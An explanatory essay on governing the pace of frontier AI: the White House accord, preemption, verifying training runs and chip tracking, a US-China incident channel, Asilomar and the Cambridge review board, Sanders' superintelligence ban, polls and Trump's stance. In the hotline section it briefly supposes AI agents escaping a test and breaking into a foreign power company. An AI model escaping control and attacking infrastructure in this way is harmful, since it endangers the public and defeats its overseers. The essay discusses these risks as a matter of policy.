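Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that a single company breaking its voluntary promises could put the public at risk. Altman thinks the accord is useful in the meantime, because the signatories agreed to develop safety standards and could discuss perplexity as part of that work.

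A federal law could also weaken the state rules through preemption, in which Congress bars states from making their own laws on the same subject. Lotz quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants to keep existing liability law, so that a company could still be sued if its carelessness caused harm, even if it had obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. He would let Congress override the states on ordinary questions such as labelling AI content, but not on frontier safety.

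Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control, but Punto Informatico notes that Trump could veto a bill. Some lawmakers want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

### Checking what another country is doing

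An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and an agreement with China would need some way to detect cheating. Large training runs are hard to hide completely because they need so much equipment. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 290,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw about 400 megawatts. Other governments could look for its power lines and cooling equipment from the air.

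Inspectors would still have to tell a training run from other uses of the same chips. To make this possible, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory, in a form inspectors could check later. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would use them to confirm that the run had produced those weights. Governments would also have to track chip sales, since a country could otherwise train its models on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

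Inspections would be easier to accept if they didn't expose commercial or military secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends developing secure and affordable methods for such inspections before governments need them. It also recommends starting with an incomplete system of inspections, which governments could quickly extend if they later agreed on stricter limits. This seems sensible because the technical work could take years and a political opportunity might not last that long.

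Some limits would be much easier to verify than others. Inspectors checking a cap on computing power need to know how many chips a country has and how it uses them. To check a cap on perplexity, they also need access to the model and a test that its developer hasn't seen. A waiting period is even harder to verify, because a few engineers could use a new model to design its successor without running any unusually large job. Inspectors would therefore need detailed records of how the developer uses the model internally. An international agreement might have to begin with a cap on computing power, even if a waiting period worked well within the United States.

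In the meantime, Amodei supports three bills on exports of chips and chip-making machinery: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. He would also stop Chinese developers from renting foreign data centres remotely. The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in 2025 would require exported advanced chips to include a way to confirm their location. This is meant to catch smugglers, but a treaty would need much the same information. China may be less willing to provide it if the United States has mainly used it to keep chips out of China.

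### The US-China channel

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. In September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue an "AI Dialogue". In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praised the reporting channel and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation.

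The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it wouldn't limit the pace of development. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think it was a deliberate attack. A quick warning could help them shut the agents out and give them a reason not to retaliate. The American government could only give that warning if it knew about the escape, which is another reason to require companies to report incidents promptly.

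The American and Chinese governments could later use the channel to announce large training runs in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of certain missile test launches. Neither had to give up any missiles, and each could compare the notices with what its own satellites detected. Advance notice of training runs would give American and Chinese officials similar practice in checking each other's claims before either government had to rely on those claims to slow down.

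## Who should decide how fast AI develops?

Regulators can't determine from test results alone how much risk is acceptable. Two people could agree that a new model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and a good chance of curing a common cancer, and still disagree about whether a company should build it. The decision could be left to developers, expert regulators, or legislatures and the voters who elect them. Or there could be no central decision, and the pace would depend on what companies choose to build and customers choose to buy.

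### The developers

Developers see what a model can do months before anyone else, and they can stop a training run the same day. After the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI restricted its frontier models without waiting for a law.

But developers also gain the most from going ahead, and understanding a model better than anyone gives an engineer no special insight into how much danger other people should have to accept. Many Americans also doubt the companies' motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. But 71% thought the companies wanted scientific and medical advances, so many people must have believed both.

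### What Asilomar left out

People who trust experts to govern themselves often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA. The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser point out in *We've Been Here Before* that nearly everyone in the group was a life scientist. The organisers also limited the discussion to laboratory safety. According to Blue and Hogan (2024) in *Getting democracy wrong*, Paul Berg thought the meeting succeeded because this limit kept it to risks that experts could realistically deal with.

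Ben Hurlbut, a historian of science, thinks the same narrowness "gets democracy wrong". As Blue and Hogan summarise his argument, society should shape technologies according to a shared idea of the public good, and not leave this solely to the people who stand to profit. At Asilomar the scientists decided which risks counted, and everyone else could only react. A meeting about containment settles how to do an experiment safely, but not who should own the results or whether anyone should alter human genes. Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy at Harvard, have called for new global institutions that would bring in a wider range of views.

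Some of the original organisers came to share part of this criticism. Many of them attended a meeting 25 years later, where participants agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited new technologies. Scientists now had large commercial interests, and the fight over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment didn't answer people's ethical and economic objections. Later meetings included more ethicists and lawyers, but inviting them doesn't give the public power over the outcome.

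Blue and Hogan make the same complaint about the 23 voluntary AI principles that the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 after an invitation-only meeting at Asilomar. They think the principles strengthened the industry's control over AI governance. Their criticism applies less well to the institute's later appeals, which called for new regulators in 2023 and for public support in 2025.

These arguments are mainly about legitimacy. They don't show that a broader meeting would have produced safer rules, or that it could have agreed on any in four days.

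### The citizens' board in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a broader process the year after Asilomar. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for experiments at P3, the second-highest level of containment. In June 1976, on the same day that federal officials announced their guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake", he said. The city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hold off on the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended this to about six. The city also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

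The board's eight citizens included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a physician, a structural engineer and a nun who worked as a nurse. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. On some evenings Harvard and MIT scientists explained their experiments, and on others people debated rival safety rules. Both sides had a reason to take part, because the city might ban the research completely if the board couldn't produce rules the council would accept.

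The board decided to let the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the federal ones. It wanted regular inspections and a five-person city committee on biological hazards. The council voted unanimously for an ordinance in February 1977. Similar groups met in other cities, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego. Aidinoff and Kaiser report that none of them simply adopted the scientists' recommendations.

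Aidinoff and Kaiser also think the clear rules and public trust helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. That is hard to prove, since companies would have wanted to be near Harvard and MIT anyway. But citizens' control didn't drive the industry away. People with no training in the field also learned enough in a few months to make a sensible decision.

The Cambridge board had a manageable question, though, because experts had already written detailed guidelines and the board had to decide whether these were good enough for particular laboratories. A similar board could probably decide whether a company's security was good enough to start a training run. Deciding how fast AI should develop in general would be much harder. Cambridge could also inspect every laboratory within city limits, whereas an AI company facing a strict local board could train its model in another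 state.

### Building deliberation into research

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, three scholars then working in Britain, tried to make such deliberation a normal part of research. Their 2013 framework for responsible innovation asks researchers and funders to do four things:

1. **Anticipate.** Consider what the technology might lead to, including uses nobody intends.
2. **Reflect.** Examine their own assumptions and motives.
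3. **Include.** Bring in the public and others whom the work could affect, early enough to matter.
4. **Respond.** Change the direction or pace of the work in light of what they learn.

The framework grew partly out of a dispute over a British project on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2011 the scientists planned to test equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high. The water was harmless, but people worried about where the research might lead. An outside panel checked the plan against five conditions before the funders would let it proceed. The panel was satisfied about safety and legal compliance but wanted more work on explaining the project, considering its future uses and learning what people thought of it. The funders postponed the test, and in 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such research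 and a dispute over a patent application.

The panel therefore influenced the decision, though the patent dispute makes it hard to say how much. Other efforts have had more modest results. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University placed social scientists and humanities scholars in laboratories to ask researchers regularly about their choices. He and his colleagues reported changes to experiments and safety practices, but these were mostly adjustments to work that continued. The European Union promoted responsible innovation throughout its 2014–2020 research programme, but Novitzky and colleagues found in 2020 that funded projects had put little of it into practice.

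Responding is the hardest step because it can mean giving something up. The British funders could insist on it because they controlled the money. An AI company could hold public meetings and write thoughtful reports about its next model without changing its schedule.

### Expert regulators

An expert agency could have much of the developers' knowledge and less of their financial interest. It could read confidential test results that a citizens' board couldn't see and update technical thresholds without waiting for a new law.

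The agency would need reliable evidence for its decisions. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that approving models one at a time would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. This is a serious objection to an agency that certifies models as safe, but a weaker one if the agency only audits a company's precautions.

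Experts with official secrets can also misuse them. After 1946, American law treated whole categories of nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produced it. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how officials used the system against scientists who criticised nuclear policy, and often refused to show the evidence to the scientists' lawyers. Despite the secrecy, the Soviet Union built a bomb within a few years. An AI agency would also have good reasons for secrecy, since it would hold details of how to attack computer systems. In a shorter essay, *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Issues in Science and Technology), the two historians recommend that people outside the field regularly review both the technology and how society uses it.

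### Would rules protect the leading companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics suspect that AI companies want this. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (The Conversation, EconoTimes, 2026) argues that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese rivals from catching up. A voluntary slowdown might also delay stricter laws and give companies time to earn back what they have spent on existing models.

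Companies can also ask for rules that are too weak. In Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, said in 2023 that OpenAI always limited its calls for regulation to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold. She said this left out everything the company was already selling.

The usual reply to the first charge is that the law can be limited to the largest developers. International Business Times UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reports Amodei saying that his rules should mainly target companies building the most advanced systems. Legislators have drafted bills this way. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that covered only developers using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and put the heaviest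 duties on those earning at least $500 million a year.

Such thresholds protect start-ups but may not protect the companies most likely to challenge the leaders. Suppose complying with the rules costs $20 million a year. A company that has just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. Lawmakers could reduce this gap by paying for inspections with a levy that rises with revenue.

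A threshold also does not determine who writes the rules. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, agreed with many of Amodei's November proposals but said Anthropic's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill. The bill, an industry draft, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. It was much weaker than what Amodei asked for a month later. Bullock suggested a fair test, in which somebody writes the strong bill Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

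### The bill to outlaw superintelligence

The best argument for letting elected lawmakers decide is that everyone would bear the risk of a catastrophe, and voters can remove legislators who judge that risk badly. The most sweeping American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit anyone in the United States from building or deploying superintelligence.

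Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which some people would say existing models already do. The later version, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human abilities in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A regulator would still have to decide which domains to count.

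The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of Utah's threshold, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice as much to train GPT-4, so the pause would cover even models no larger than some in use in 2023. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

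Congress would therefore require companies to have permission, but the department would decide how hard it was to get. Since the president nominates the head of a cabinet department, a president who opposed the law could choose someone who would approve nearly everything. A president who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Opponents object that China could continue while the United States stopped. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan didn't give up American missiles until the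 Soviet Union agreed to do the same, whereas an American ban on superintelligence could begin without an international agreement, though the bill would make it US policy to seek one.

The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Even if every Democrat supported the ban, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Democrats are also divided. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because they want to protect their own committees' powers.

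The main practical weakness of legislatures is that they act slowly. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, wants to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that this would give Congress time to write good laws (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). But Congress would first have to pass the halt, which would be at least as controversial as those laws.

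Sanders has also proposed giving the public half the shares in the largest AI companies. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presents this as democratic control. The proposal might work against his other bill, because the public, as half owner, would lose money when the companies slowed down.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast. The main evidence from 2026 is Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), also found that most of the 2,000 adults questioned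 online favoured caution.

| Poll | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | How AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% at about the right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How AI is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The share of respondents choosing "too fast" was almost the same in February and September, although the public learned of several AI break-ins in between. Pew and AP-NORC gave respondents different answer choices, so the similarity doesn't prove that the break-ins had no effect. Many people in both parties thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll.

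Pollsters get larger majorities when one answer sounds irresponsible. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% of respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% wanted them to move quickly despite mistakes. Few people will say they want mistakes, and the choice would have been harder if the question had also mentioned a drawback of slower progress, such as later medical treatments or China taking the lead in AI.

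People may also want slower AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his main worry was losing his job, which a six-week delay to improve a laboratory's security would do little to prevent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* finds that voters who have to choose worry more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control.

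The polls also don't show that the public trusts anyone to set the pace. In a 2023 survey reported by Vox, 82% of voters didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. CBS News found that by May 2026, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. The respondents in all these polls were American, though the decision would affect people everywhere.

### Leaving it to markets and users

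The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. By this reasoning, a hospital can judge better than an official in Washington whether the benefits of an AI diagnostic system outweigh its errors. If companies move at different speeds, customers can reward those that best balance speed and safety. And no single authority can mistakenly hold everyone back, as US drug regulators did with strep A vaccines.

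This works well when the buyer also bears the risk, which was not the case with the polygraph, or lie detector. The employer chose the machine, and an honest applicant lost the job if it was wrong. Judges began refusing polygraph results as evidence in the 1920s, but employers could use the tests freely. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology cites an official 1983 estimate that American employers outside the federal government gave job applicants more than a million tests a year. In 1988, Congress prohibited most private employers from using the polygraph.

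Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of the harm it does to strangers, but only up to what it owns. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it. It would therefore have too little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, including human extinction, after which nobody could sue.

### The Trump administration's position

The Trump administration comes closest to letting companies set the pace. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump sees AI leadership as a contest with China and believes minimal regulation will help the United States win it, and that he and his allies dismiss safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. In September he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said wouldn't happen, according to *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026). He has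 encouraged "self-policing", and in June he created a voluntary process for companies to show the government their models before release.

But the administration also intervenes when others try to set the pace, which it would not do if it left AI to the market. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's AI bill, even though a Republican had written it and a House committee had approved it without dissent. The bill died in the Senate. Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) reports that Trump also threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad.

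In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. The House's FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing their own rules on audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. The dispute is partly about which level of government should decide, and the outcome could determine whether any American law limits frontier AI before Congress acts.

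Trump said in September that the only thing the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)). Presidents can act much faster than Congress, and may have to if an AI system escapes. But a rule that depends on a president's judgment may not outlast their term, and companies plan their data centres years ahead.

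Trump's position has moved slightly since then. In November he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. The commentator Bill O'Reilly said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a law regulating AI, but Trump has not ruled out a veto.
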